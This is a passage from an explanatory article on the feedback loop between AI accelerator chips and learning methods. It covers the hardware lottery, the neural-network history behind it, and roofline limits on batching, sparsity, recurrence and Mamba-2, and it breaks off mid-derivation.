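# Hardware-software feedback loops in machine learning: do chips and learning methods lock each other in?

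## What is the feedback loop between AI chips and AI research?

The hardware-software feedback loop in machine learning is the process by which learning methods and computer chips shape one another. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to examples. Its larger systems, chatbots among them, would be impractical without specialised chips. The loop has four steps:

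1. A learning method runs well on the chips that already exist.
2. Researchers adopt the method and refine it, along with the software around it.
3. The method becomes the main work that customers buy chips to do.
4. Chip makers design the next chips for that work, so the method runs better than before.

Step four leads back to step one. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space podcast interview from early 2026, Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, said the process "kind of goes both ways." He explained that Google's chip designers try to guess what researchers will want to compute two to six years ahead, while researchers adapt their models to the chips they are going to have.

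The disagreement is about whether the loop has only made a good method cheap to run or has led the whole field to overlook better ones.

### The arithmetic and the machines that do it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters. The network processes an example, then a procedure measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Inference means using the trained network, for instance to answer a question. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

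Nearly all the arithmetic in training and inference is dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies two full tables of numbers. The network stores its parameters in tables, represents each token as a row of numbers, and multiplies the rows by the tables. According to JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online book by Google DeepMind engineers, inference takes two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes six, because calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes another four.

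The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has two kinds of layer. Dense (or "feed-forward") layers process each token separately by multiplying its row by large tables. Attention layers mix information between tokens. They first turn each token's row into a query, a key and a value. They then multiply queries by keys to score how relevant one token is to another, use a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and blend the values using those weights. All of this except the softmax is matrix multiplication. Many recent transformers are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, but each expert is still a small stack of dense tables.

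Matrix multiplication makes up a larger share of the operations in larger models. A dense layer whose tokens are rows of 4,096 numbers performs roughly 25,000 matrix operations for every number handled by its one non-matrix step, according to the formulas in the JAX chapter. Doubling the row length doubles the ratio. Mickeler, Lion and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers*, put matrix multiplication at 99.43% of all operations in GPT-2, an early language model, when it reads 8,192 tokens.

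An accelerator is a chip built to do this arithmetic much faster than a general-purpose processor. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, originally built to draw images. Google's alternative is the TPU, or tensor processing unit. JAX's *How to Think About TPUs* describes it as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. Nvidia, the largest GPU maker, accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

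A modern Nvidia GPU has two kinds of arithmetic circuit: ordinary cores, which can do any calculation but handle one number at a time, and tensor cores, which do only matrix multiplication but process a whole block of numbers per instruction. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, compares the two on the H100, a chip released in 2022. In each of the chip's repeated processing units, the tensor cores complete 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, while the ordinary cores complete 256 on 32-bit numbers, a ratio of sixteen to one. A method that cannot use the tensor cores therefore leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

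Few researchers program these circuits directly. They write a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and the framework calls kernels, small programs that specialists have tuned to carry out one operation on one type of chip. A compiler translates the model into instructions for the chip and often merges several steps into one to access memory less often. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) reports that this software determines how much of a chip's speed a program gets in practice. If the software doesn't support an operation, the work may run on a slower processor instead. Even ordinary workloads run well below a chip's peak speed. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of large GPU clusters and found that training programs reached about 20% of peak arithmetic speed on average. They consider 35% to 50% healthy.

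### One turn of the loop

In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, an episode of Dwarkesh Podcast recorded in early 2025, transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer remarked that "the algorithms are following the hardware". Chips had become very fast at arithmetic but comparatively slow at moving data. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes on the order of N³ operations but moves only about N² numbers, and this high ratio of operations to bytes moved, called arithmetic intensity, suits it unusually well to such chips. In Shazeer's account, deep learning took off roughly because people could build it out of matrix multiplication. Dean added that Google then built TPUs as little more than low-precision machines for matrix multiplication, "and then once you have that then you want to exploit it."

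Researchers often recast a problem as a chain of matrix multiplications so that they can immediately benefit from decades of work on compilers and accelerators, as Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe in Computer Architecture Today, a blog on chip design. Designs that are hard to express this way are at a disadvantage. JAX's 2025 book *How to Scale Your Model* warns that promising designs routinely fail because they run inefficiently at scale, or because nobody puts in the work to make them efficient. Its introduction says that the field had several competing kinds of network five years earlier, but "now we mostly just have the Transformer."

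Chips then became better suited to the transformer. Pedersen and colleagues report that the speed of Nvidia's tensor cores rose from 125 to 989 trillion operations per second between the V100 and the H100, while the ordinary cores improved far less. They say Nvidia used its transistors mainly for tensor cores.

A side effect was that softmax became slow relative to matrix multiplication, because it needs an exponential for every score and tensor cores cannot compute exponentials. In the GPT-2 example of Mickeler and colleagues, softmax makes up 0.56% of the operations but can still take 22% of the time. If matrix multiplication fills the rest, one softmax operation takes about fifty times as long as one matrix operation. Programmers responded by rewriting FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, so that its latest version approximates the exponential with simple integer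 arithmetic. Nvidia also changed its chips. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), the company doubled the speed of the relevant units between Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, and for the newer Rubin it reports exponentials up to four times as fast. Nvidia improved the circuits for this minor function because so many customers run attention. Chip makers have much less reason to speed up an awkward step in a method with few users.

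Sometimes the loop doesn't start by itself. Shazeer's example is low precision, which means storing each number in fewer bits. People who write algorithms will decline it because it adds risk and irritation and may not run any faster on existing chips, while chip designers consult those same people about what to build. His answer is co-design, which means designing the model, software and chip together. Google did something like this with its first TPU, which it built entirely around 8-bit integers because some early evidence suggested that models would tolerate them. Low precision has since succeeded widely. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, according to Epoch AI, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed.

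### The hardware lottery

The best-known idea in this area, the hardware lottery, is older than most of these chips and narrower than the feedback loop. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) for cases where an idea succeeds because it fits the software and chips of its day, whether or not it is "superior to alternative research directions."

The definition covers software as much as hardware. It also concerns only why a method wins, so a method could win the lottery and still be the best one available.

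A lottery in this sense selects ideas only once. The hardware is a given, and the ideas it suits best do well. Hooker's central example is neural networks, which were long neglected until researchers borrowed GPUs that had been designed for video games, without neural networks in mind. She observes that machine learning researchers had come to treat hardware as fixed, something to work around.

The learning methods that succeed on current chips shape the design of the next ones, so earlier successes affect which methods succeed later. Hooker anticipated this. She reports that a chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than three years, which pushes designers towards models that already have commercial customers. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg compare the outcome to the Matthew effect, the tendency of advantage to go to those who already have it. They call the loop virtuous for anyone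 who accepts the current approach, but vicious if it leads people to overlook other approaches.

Because hardware changes, it can also come to support methods that earlier chips handled badly. The chips of 2020 were poorly suited to some ways of shrinking neural networks, but Hooker expected the next few generations of chips or kernels to correct this bias.

### Three claims

Arguments about the loop often run together three claims that need different evidence.

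- Influence: chips affect which methods researchers use.
- Reinforcement: the influence strengthens itself, because new chips widen the lead of the methods already in front.
- Loss: the result is worse than a reachable alternative, meaning another combination of method, software and chip that people could build at a cost worth paying.

Influence is the easiest claim to support. The sixteen-to-one gap on the H100 is a strong incentive, and the people who respond to it say that they do. Dean was asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast what AI would look like if the cost of memory had fallen faster than the cost of arithmetic, and he supposed it would make "a lot more lookups into very large memories." Shazeer was less sure, but neither assumed that the same methods would have won.

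For chips and research to reinforce each other, there must be a trend over time, such as the growth of Nvidia's tensor cores. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, shows the same pattern. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) reports that between AMD's last two generations, the 16-bit matrix rate of each compute unit doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 operations per clock, while ordinary arithmetic stayed at 128. These figures show a growing advantage for matrix multiplication, but not necessarily for the transformer, because any rival built from large matrix multiplications gains from the same circuits. The faster exponentials benefit a narrower set of methods, namely attention and anything else that uses that function.

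It is much harder to show that the field has lost anything to this feedback, because that depends on whether other ideas would have succeeded on different hardware, which Hooker concedes is hard to model. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), an essay critical of the field's reliance on one design, acknowledges that the hardware lottery never proved the alternatives superior, but argues that the feedback can make a common design look inevitable.

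There is also a serious argument that the current methods won on merit, which Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg present even though they worry about a trap. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, holds that the methods that make the best use of growing computation win in the end, and neural networks have done that. Concentrating on one kind of machine also lets improvements build on each other. Physics may favor the current methods too. Dean told Latent Space that moving a number from the far side of a chip can take about a thousand picojoules of energy, while the multiplication itself takes less than one. Moving data takes energy on every digital chip, which favors methods that use each number many times once it has arrived, as matrix multiplication does.

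Sutton's test depends partly on the chips, though. The growing supply of computation for sale has mostly been for matrix multiplication, so methods that need other operations have had less computation to scale with. How much this weakens the argument depends on whether anyone could have made those other operations as cheap.

So evidence that hardware influences research does not show that it has held research back. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the hardware lottery as double-edged because existing hardware can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what already works, or delay an idea that does not fit. Evidence of a feedback loop is not enough either, since the loop may reinforce the best method there is. Research can also lose out without a feedback loop, if fixed hardware leads researchers to pick the wrong idea.

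A loss might last because a field is at a local optimum or locked in. A local optimum is a state that no small or one-sided change improves, though a better state may exist. Lock-in is a state in which switching costs keep people with an option even when another would serve them better. The economist Brian Arthur traced such outcomes to positive feedback, and *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies his account to AI, where hardware, models, software and skills have developed around one another. On that account, feedback can settle a field on one technology even if the alternatives are no worse. Switching costs hold people to a method equally firmly whether it is good or poor.

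## Did unsuitable hardware hold back neural networks?

The history of neural networks is a good place to look for progress lost to unsuitable hardware, because researchers neglected the idea for years and its later success showed that it worked. Hooker calls the years of neglect "The Lost Decades."

### Hooker's account

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the algorithms they needed for deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to a network's error and therefore how to adjust it. Hooker dates its first invention to 1963, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues with making it popular in the 1980s. Convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image, date from 1982, and Yann LeCun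 trained one with backpropagation at Bell Labs in 1989. Yet by Hooker's count, it took about three decades for most researchers to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

She attributes much of the delay to the CPU, the general-purpose processor in ordinary computers. A CPU can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, but it handles few at a time, and its data arrives from memory through a single channel. Matrix multiplication consists of many small multiplications that don't depend on one another, but a CPU of the period worked through them more or less in order and often had to wait for the next numbers to arrive from memory.

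Chip makers had little reason to build specialised chips. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. While the prediction held, a company that spent years on a specialised chip could expect the next general-purpose one to overtake it.

Symbolic AI, the leading approach from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, had better tools than neural network research did. Its programs drew conclusions from facts and rules that researchers wrote down. The programming languages Lisp and Prolog handled logical expressions well, and AI students had to master one or both for most of the period up to the mid-1990s. Hooker says neural network researchers had no language that clearly suited them until Matlab appeared in 1992, and most wrote in low-level languages such as C++.

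*A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) quotes an interview in which Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, describes trying neural networks as a student. He heard Hinton speak at Berkeley in about 1981, and he and his fellow students built a network from scratch. On their first real problem it ran for two days without converging, so they gave up and went back to knowledge-based systems.

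GPUs gave researchers more suitable hardware. Drawing a scene in a video game means doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels, so GPU designers had filled their chips with small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Matrix multiplication can use those units too. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022), Dean reports that two researchers ran a neural network nearly twenty times as fast on a GPU in 2004. In 2008 another group ran some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times as fast as the best CPU version.

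### The 16,000-core comparison

Hooker illustrates the difference with two experiments. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network of about a billion parameters on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Single units in the network still came to respond to faces, human bodies or cats. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, found similar units in a somewhat larger network using only three GPU servers, which they reported could train a billion-parameter network in a couple of days.

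Hooker writes that the second group used two CPU cores and four GPUs, but the paper describes three servers, each with four GPUs and two four-core processors, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. She seems to have counted one server instead of three, and its processors as cores. The gap between the two groups' hardware is still very large. The Register (2013) put the cost at about $1 million for Google's machines and $20,000 for the GPU system.

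So CPUs could do the job, but at roughly fifty times the price. Coates and colleagues thought that few deep learning researchers could get that many machines.

GPUs did not suit the network perfectly either. Each unit took input from only a small patch of the image, so most entries in the table of parameters were zero. The first GPU code that Coates and colleagues wrote for it reached 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the network, grouping the units into blocks and having every unit in a block take input from the same patch. This turned the work into many small dense matrix multiplications, and the speed of the main step rose to 885 billion operations per second. Researchers were already reshaping a model to fit the chip four years before Nvidia's first tensor cores.

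Extra computation did not improve the results by itself. Coates and colleagues also trained a network with 11 billion parameters. Its best units reached 86.5% accuracy on faces and 69.4% on cats, compared with 88.2% and 73.0% for the 1.8-billion-parameter network. They concluded that they had not yet found the algorithms and architecture to take advantage of the larger size.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, changed most researchers' minds about neural networks. It describes a network with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, that won the 2012 ImageNet competition in object recognition. According to LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, the error rate fell from 25% to 16%, counting an error whenever the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky and colleagues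 relied on very efficient GPU code, but they also used a type of unit that trains faster and a new way to keep the network from merely memorising its examples. LeCun adds that groups at Microsoft, Stanford and elsewhere had already run convolutional networks on GPUs, without the same effect.

### The wrong hardware, or too little of it?

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, whose company sells the hardware, gives hardware most of the credit. He argued in a talk that many of the algorithms had existed since the 1980s, as MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019) reports.

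LeCun spreads the credit more widely. He gives four reasons why neural networks lost favour in the mid-1990s:

- Computers were slow.
- Few applications justified the cost of collecting a large labelled dataset.
- Flexible software for neural networks took great effort to write.
- Many research institutions were reluctant to release their code.

His reasons for the revival around 2013 nearly mirror these: better methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and open-source libraries.

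There is good evidence that data mattered. Where researchers had enough labelled examples, neural networks worked on the computers of the time. By the late 1990s, a system from LeCun's team was reading between 10% and 20% of bank cheques in the United States. Machine learning researchers lost interest in neural networks during the same decade, which is hard to explain by hardware alone.

Researchers neglected neural networks partly as a matter of taste. LeCun says that convolutional networks were setting records in several image recognition tasks before 2012, but that computer vision researchers largely ignored them. In the interview that Liu quotes, Norvig's interviewer recalls Daphne Koller, a Stanford computer scientist, telling him in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but that the approach was too ad hoc to deserve much attention.

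The software explanation holds up because most researchers lacked a shared program, though Lisp itself was probably not the obstacle. In 1987, LeCun and Léon Bottou began writing a neural network simulator that users controlled through a dialect of Lisp. It had automatic differentiation, which today's frameworks use to work out how to adjust the parameters. But AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, did not release the code until 2002, under the name Lush. Hooker counts Lush among the first signs of a healthier software ecosystem.

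Slow hardware also explains part of the shortage of data and techniques. Training even a simple convolutional network could take weeks on a 1990s workstation, so each new technique took a long time to test. Labeling a million images also made little sense when no available computer could learn from them in a reasonable time.

Hooker argues that CPUs were the wrong kind of machine for neural networks, but the computers of 1990 may have been too weak whatever their design. Dean wrote his undergraduate thesis that year on training one network with many processors, hoping that 64 would be enough. He now estimates that neural networks needed about a million times the computing power available then.

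The hardware figures fit his estimate. LeCun puts a typical workstation of the 1990s at 10 million operations per second. The 12 GPUs in the 2013 experiment could do about a trillion each, so together they were 1.2 million times as fast. GPUs were perhaps 20 to 70 times as fast as CPUs of the same date. The rest of the increase, a factor of at least 17,000, came from years of general progress in chips and from using 12 GPUs at once.

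LeCun describes an even earlier delay of the same kind. Until the 1980s, most neural networks used units that could only be on or off, largely because multiplication was so slow. Backpropagation needs units whose outputs vary smoothly, and these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications per second.

### Machines that did suit neural networks

Researchers ran backpropagation on some massively parallel computers of the 1980s and measured speed in connections per second. A connection is a link between two units and has its own parameter. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) reports the first figure below, and *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2* (Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues) reports the others.

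| Machine | Type | Million connections per second |
|---|---|---|
| IBM GF11 | Experimental parallel computer, 356 processors working | 900 |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | Parallel computer, 65,536 one-bit processors | 180 |
| Cray X-MP | Supercomputer | 50 |
| Convex C-1 | Small supercomputer | 3.6 |
| Sun 3 | Workstation | 0.25 |
| Symbolics 3600 | Computer for running Lisp | 0.035 |

The comparison is rough because the GF11 figure covers training, while the CM-2 figure covers only the forward pass, in which the network calculates its output. The CM-2 trained at 40 million connections per second.

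Hooker lists the Connection Machine among computers whose designers favoured logic programming and which suited neural networks poorly. These measurements contradict her. Although Zhang and colleagues worked for the manufacturer and had a reason to show the machine at its best, it ran a neural network hundreds of times as fast as a workstation. The Symbolics computer supports her broader point better, because its makers did design it for Lisp and it was about seven times slower than the Sun.

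Witbrock and Zagha also ran into the memory problem that Hooker describes. Moving parameters to and from the GF11's main memory would have taken more than twice as long as the arithmetic, so they fetched one bundle of parameters at a time and used it on several training examples before fetching the next. This raised the arithmetic intensity. Programmers still use this method, called batching. The GF11's processors also could not calculate exponentials, so they looked up the values in a table.

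Few people could use these machines. GF11 was a single experimental computer at an IBM laboratory. Its peak speed with all 566 processors was 11.4 billion operations per second, about a thousandth of what 12 GPUs offered in 2013. But researchers routinely used Warp, a parallel computer with ten processors, to train networks that recognised roads for a robot vehicle, according to *Neural network simulation at Warp speed* (1988).

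Companies also built chips specifically for neural networks. In Computer Architecture Today, Reetuparna Das of the University of Michigan lists many makers, including Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments. A Swiss machine, MANTRA I, performed matrix operations on a grid of up to 40 by 40 processors, an arrangement she also finds in today's accelerators. Intel's 1989 ETANN chip, described in The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*, represented numbers as analog signals and had 64 neurons and 10,240 connections.

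Engineers at Bell Labs built a chip called ANNA to run convolutional networks. LeCun, who worked in the group, says it was about 500 times as fast as the best workstations and read handwritten zip codes with comparable accuracy. It came close to commercial use, but the company chose software on standard signal-processing chips instead. Within two years, commercially available reprogrammable chips could run the same networks at the same speed.

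ANNA's failure suggests that unsuitable hardware was not the only obstacle. LeCun's explanation is that exotic chips are hard to bring to market and that the performance of a whole system matters more than raw speed. Many of the other chips were too inflexible, or implemented types of network with no proven use. ANNA also sped up only the running of a network, while researchers spent weeks waiting for training. With few applications to pay for later versions, a specialised chip soon lost its lead to general-purpose ones, much as Hooker says. These failures show that a fast chip also needs software, flexibility and enough customers to pay for its successors, not that hardware was unimportant.

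LeCun attributes the success of GPUs to their wide availability, generality, ease of programming and well-supported software. Gamers were already paying for each new generation.

### How long was the delay?

The speedups Dean reports give a rough estimate of how long the wrong kind of chip delayed neural networks. If CPUs doubled in speed every two years, a chip 20 times as fast was about nine years ahead of them, and one 70 times as fast was about twelve years ahead. A cheap, programmable parallel chip might therefore have brought the revival forward by up to a decade. The true figure is probably lower, because the larger speedup was a best case and large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks before the internet. Most of Hooker's three decades would have passed anyway, because computers of every kind were too slow.

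A delay of several years is still a real loss for an idea that turned out to be very good. But it happened without a feedback loop, since GPU makers were not yet designing for neural networks. Chips that were designed for neural networks in the 1990s failed commercially, and the chip that ended the delay was made for a different market.

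## Why do some learning methods run so much faster than others on the same chip?

On GF11 in 1989, fetching a neural network's parameter from memory took longer than using it, and engineers had to work around this. Accelerators still have this problem, and it slows some learning methods far more than others. Engineers estimate the effect with the roofline model, which *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) proposed for programs on multicore processors.

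### The roofline

A chip has to do the arithmetic and also move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* starts from the time each task takes:

- time for arithmetic = operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed
- time for moving data = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. A chip can usually do both tasks at once, so a program takes at least as long as the slower task. Dividing the number of operations by that time gives the roofline rule:

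attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

If the two tasks don't overlap at all, their times add up, which at most doubles the total.

On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, the line slopes upwards while memory is the limit and goes flat once arithmetic is the limit. The corner is the break-even point, which equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of slides from a supercomputing course, labels it "machine balance".

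For the B200, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists 36 PFLOP/s, or 36,000 trillion operations per second, for eight GPUs working on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes a special pattern of zeros that doubles the rate, so one GPU reaches 2.25 PFLOP/s on ordinary dense tables. Nvidia's *DGX B200* page lists a bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second for eight GPUs, or 8 terabytes per second each. The break-even point is therefore about 281 operations per byte.

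Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, about 137 billion. The chip reads two tables and writes a third, which at two bytes per number comes to about 101 million bytes. That is 1,365 operations per byte, nearly five times the break-even point, so arithmetic limits the speed.

If the program instead multiplies one of those tables by a single row of numbers, the chip still has to read the whole table but uses each number in it for only one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic intensity is therefore about 1, and memory limits the B200 to 0.36% of its peak speed. The full matrix product requires 4,096 times as much arithmetic but takes only about 15 times as long.

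| 16-bit operation on a B200 | Operations per byte | Speed limit (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096-square table times another | 1,365 | 2,250 | 100% |
| 4,096-square table times 32 rows | 31.5 | 252 | 11% |
| 4,096-square table times one row | 1 | 8 | 0.36% |
| Dot product of two long rows | 0.5 | 4 | 0.18% |

Real programs fall short of these upper limits. Even on well-suited work, Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually reach only 80% to 85% of their peak, according to How To Scale Your Model. The book's introduction says a chip can easily run at a tenth of its rated speed if it spends too much time moving parameters around.

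Each kind of circuit also has its own roofline. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*, a 2024 blog post, gives the H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication and 67 trillion for other arithmetic. The H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, so the break-even points are 295 and 20 operations per byte. An operation that can't use the tensor cores needs much less data reuse to reach its top speed, but that speed is about 15 times lower.

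Modal, a cloud computing company, explains in its GPU glossary that break-even points have risen because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. But the newer B200 has a slightly lower break-even point (281) than the H100 (295).

### What makes a method slow

Speed depends heavily on batch size, here the number of rows that a program multiplies by a table at once. The chip uses each parameter once per row, so as long as the batch is small compared with the table, the arithmetic intensity roughly equals the batch size. How To Scale Your Model gives a rule of thumb that a matrix multiplication needs about 240 tokens per batch on a TPU, and close to 300 on a GPU, before arithmetic becomes the limit. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers hardly changes the threshold, because it halves the bytes but doubles the speed of the arithmetic.

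A method that learns from one example at a time may have a batch of only one row. A chatbot replying to one person also has a batch of one row, since it produces one token at a time. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), Meta's open model LLaMA-3 8B has 16 gigabytes of parameters. A B200 would need 2 milliseconds to read them but only about 0.007 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token.

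Companies get round this by batching many users' requests together. But batching doesn't help with attention, because each conversation has its own stored keys and values. Patel and Singh put these at 0.54 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens with the same model. With 100 users, the chip would read 54 gigabytes of keys and values for every 16 gigabytes of parameters. Any method that gives each example its own table of parameters has the same problem. How To Scale Your Model works through an example with 8-bit numbers where the arithmetic intensity stays at about 2 however large the batch.

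Recurrent networks face a similar limit during training. They read a text one token at a time and carry forward a state, a set of numbers that summarises what they have read so far. In the classic design, each step multiplies the previous step's state by a table of parameters, so it can't begin until the previous step has finished.

Suppose a chip trains on eight texts of 4,096 tokens each. A transformer can work on all the tokens at once, so it multiplies 32,768 rows by each table. A recurrent network multiplies eight rows by its state table and repeats this 4,096 times in sequence. Each of these smaller multiplications has an arithmetic intensity of about 8, which limits a B200 to 3% of its peak speed.

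Programmers can raise that limit if the table fits in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. But the 4,096 steps still have to run one after another, and each adds a delay. As Modal points out, the roofline leaves out these delays, so a sequential method can run even slower than the rule predicts. Transformers lose much of their advantage when they generate text, because each new token depends on the one before.

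Many networks still work well after researchers set most of their parameters to zero. These sparse networks do need less arithmetic, because multiplying by zero is unnecessary. But in unstructured sparsity the zeros can fall anywhere in the table of parameters, and tensor cores process whole blocks of numbers, so they could skip only blocks that are entirely zero. If 90% of the entries are zero at random, the chance that a 16-by-16 block contains only zeros is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. The tensor cores therefore multiply the zeros along with everything else and save no time.

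A program could instead pick out the non-zero entries and multiply them on the ordinary cores. On an H100 those cores are 15 times slower, so a network with 90% zeros would take one and a half times as long, even though it needs only a tenth of the operations. It would match the original speed at about 93% zeros if there were no other overheads. But the program must also store the position of every non-zero entry, which can double the bytes per parameter, and fetch inputs scattered across memory, which delivers numbers in contiguous stretches. Patel and Singh conclude that general-purpose hardware handles this kind of irregular access poorly.

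Sparsity looks more useful when reading from memory is the bottleneck. A chip serving one user spends nearly all its time reading parameters, so leaving out 90% of them could help even if each remaining one took twice the space.

Nvidia supports a regular pattern instead, in which two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Its circuits can rely on this pattern, and the 36 PFLOP/s figure is based on it. The pattern can at most double the speed of the arithmetic, and researchers have to arrange the zeros to fit it. Coates and colleagues made a similar concession in 2013, when they regrouped their network's scattered connections into dense blocks.

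Branching, in which a program does different things for different inputs, also wastes capacity. An Nvidia GPU sends each instruction to a group of 32 processing lanes. If half the lanes need one calculation and half need another, the group does the two in turn, with half the lanes idle each time. A method that follows rules or searches a tree of possibilities may branch at almost every step.

Mixtures of experts also branch, but software can sort the tokens by expert so that each expert does an ordinary dense multiplication on its own tokens. Splitting the tokens this way requires a much larger batch. If every token goes to 2 of 64 experts, each expert receives one token in 32, and a B200 needs a batch of about 9,000 tokens to bring every expert up to the break-even point. Routing also takes time, and all the experts must stay in memory, as Patel and Singh note.

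### How utilisation biases comparisons

The time a method takes depends on how many operations it needs and on what share of the chip's speed it reaches:

time = operations ÷ (peak arithmetic speed × utilisation)

Suppose a standard method needs 10²¹ operations to train a model and reaches 40% utilisation. One B200 would take 13 days. A new method gets the same result with a tenth of the operations but reaches only 2% utilisation, so it takes 26 days. It would need 4% utilisation to match the standard method's time.

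The new method needs a tenth as many operations but takes twice as long. Researchers could also compare the methods' energy use, and the choice of measure can determine which method ranks higher.

Counting operations comes closest to judging a method separately from the chip, but it favors some methods because it ignores the time and energy needed to move data. It therefore underestimates the time and energy that a method with little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic would need on any similar chip.

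Running time depends on the method, the chip and the kernels together, and comparing by it is the right test for someone who has already bought the chips. Energy use is closer to a measure of the physical resources a method needs, but a chip also draws power while its arithmetic circuits wait for data, so a method badly matched to the chip can look poor on this measure too.

Researchers who design language models mostly count operations and measure time. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) plots model quality against both. Researchers also often give every model about the same number of parameters and the same training text, which roughly equalises the operations, and then measure speed separately. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 billion tokens of text. Hardware researchers more often consider energy. Patel and Singh's review, for example, compares chips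 by tokens per joule.

Running time tends to determine which methods get scaled up. According to the introduction to JAX's book, a 20% gain on benchmarks is "irrelevant" if it comes with a 20% loss in roofline efficiency.

If a learning method loses to another when both get the same running time, that is weak evidence against it, because a different chip might reverse the result. A loss when both get the same number of operations is harder to blame on hardware. Even then, the slower method's designers may have had less opportunity to tune it, since a method that takes twice as long gets half as many trial runs on the same budget.

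### How Mamba became Mamba-2

Researchers can sometimes change a method so that it suits the chip. State space models are a well-documented example. A state space model is a recurrent network with a simple, linear update:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ
yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Here xₜ is one of the input numbers for token t, hₜ is a state of N numbers, and yₜ is the output. The matrix A determines how the old state carries over into the new one, B how the input enters the new state, and C how the output is read from it. The state stays the same size however long the text is. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, and it stores keys and values for the whole text.

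In an early version called S4, the matrices were the same for every token. This let researchers rewrite the recurrence as a convolution and train on all the tokens in parallel. Mamba, which Gu and Dao published in 2023, varies the update from token to token, so an important word can change the state more than a filler word. This made it much better at language but ruled out the convolution.

Mamba instead uses a parallel scan, which combines neighbouring steps into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. The scan avoids processing the text one token at a time, but it runs on the ordinary cores. This typically limited Mamba to a state of 16 numbers per input channel, according to *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*.

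Dao and Gu restricted the state matrix so that Mamba-2 could use the tensor cores. Mamba's matrix is diagonal, so each number in the state shrinks by its own decay factor at every step. Mamba-2's matrix is a single number times the identity matrix, so all the numbers in a channel's state shrink by the same factor, which is also shared across a group of 64 or 128 channels called a head. In a head with 64 channels and a state size of 64, one decay factor per token applies to 4,096 numbers, whereas Mamba would use a separate factor for each.

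The restriction pays off when the recurrence is written out in full. An input at token j enters the state through Bⱼ, shrinks at every later step, and reaches the output at token i through Cᵢ. Its contribution to that output is

(aᵢ × … × aⱼ₊₁) × (Cᵢ · Bⱼ) × xⱼ

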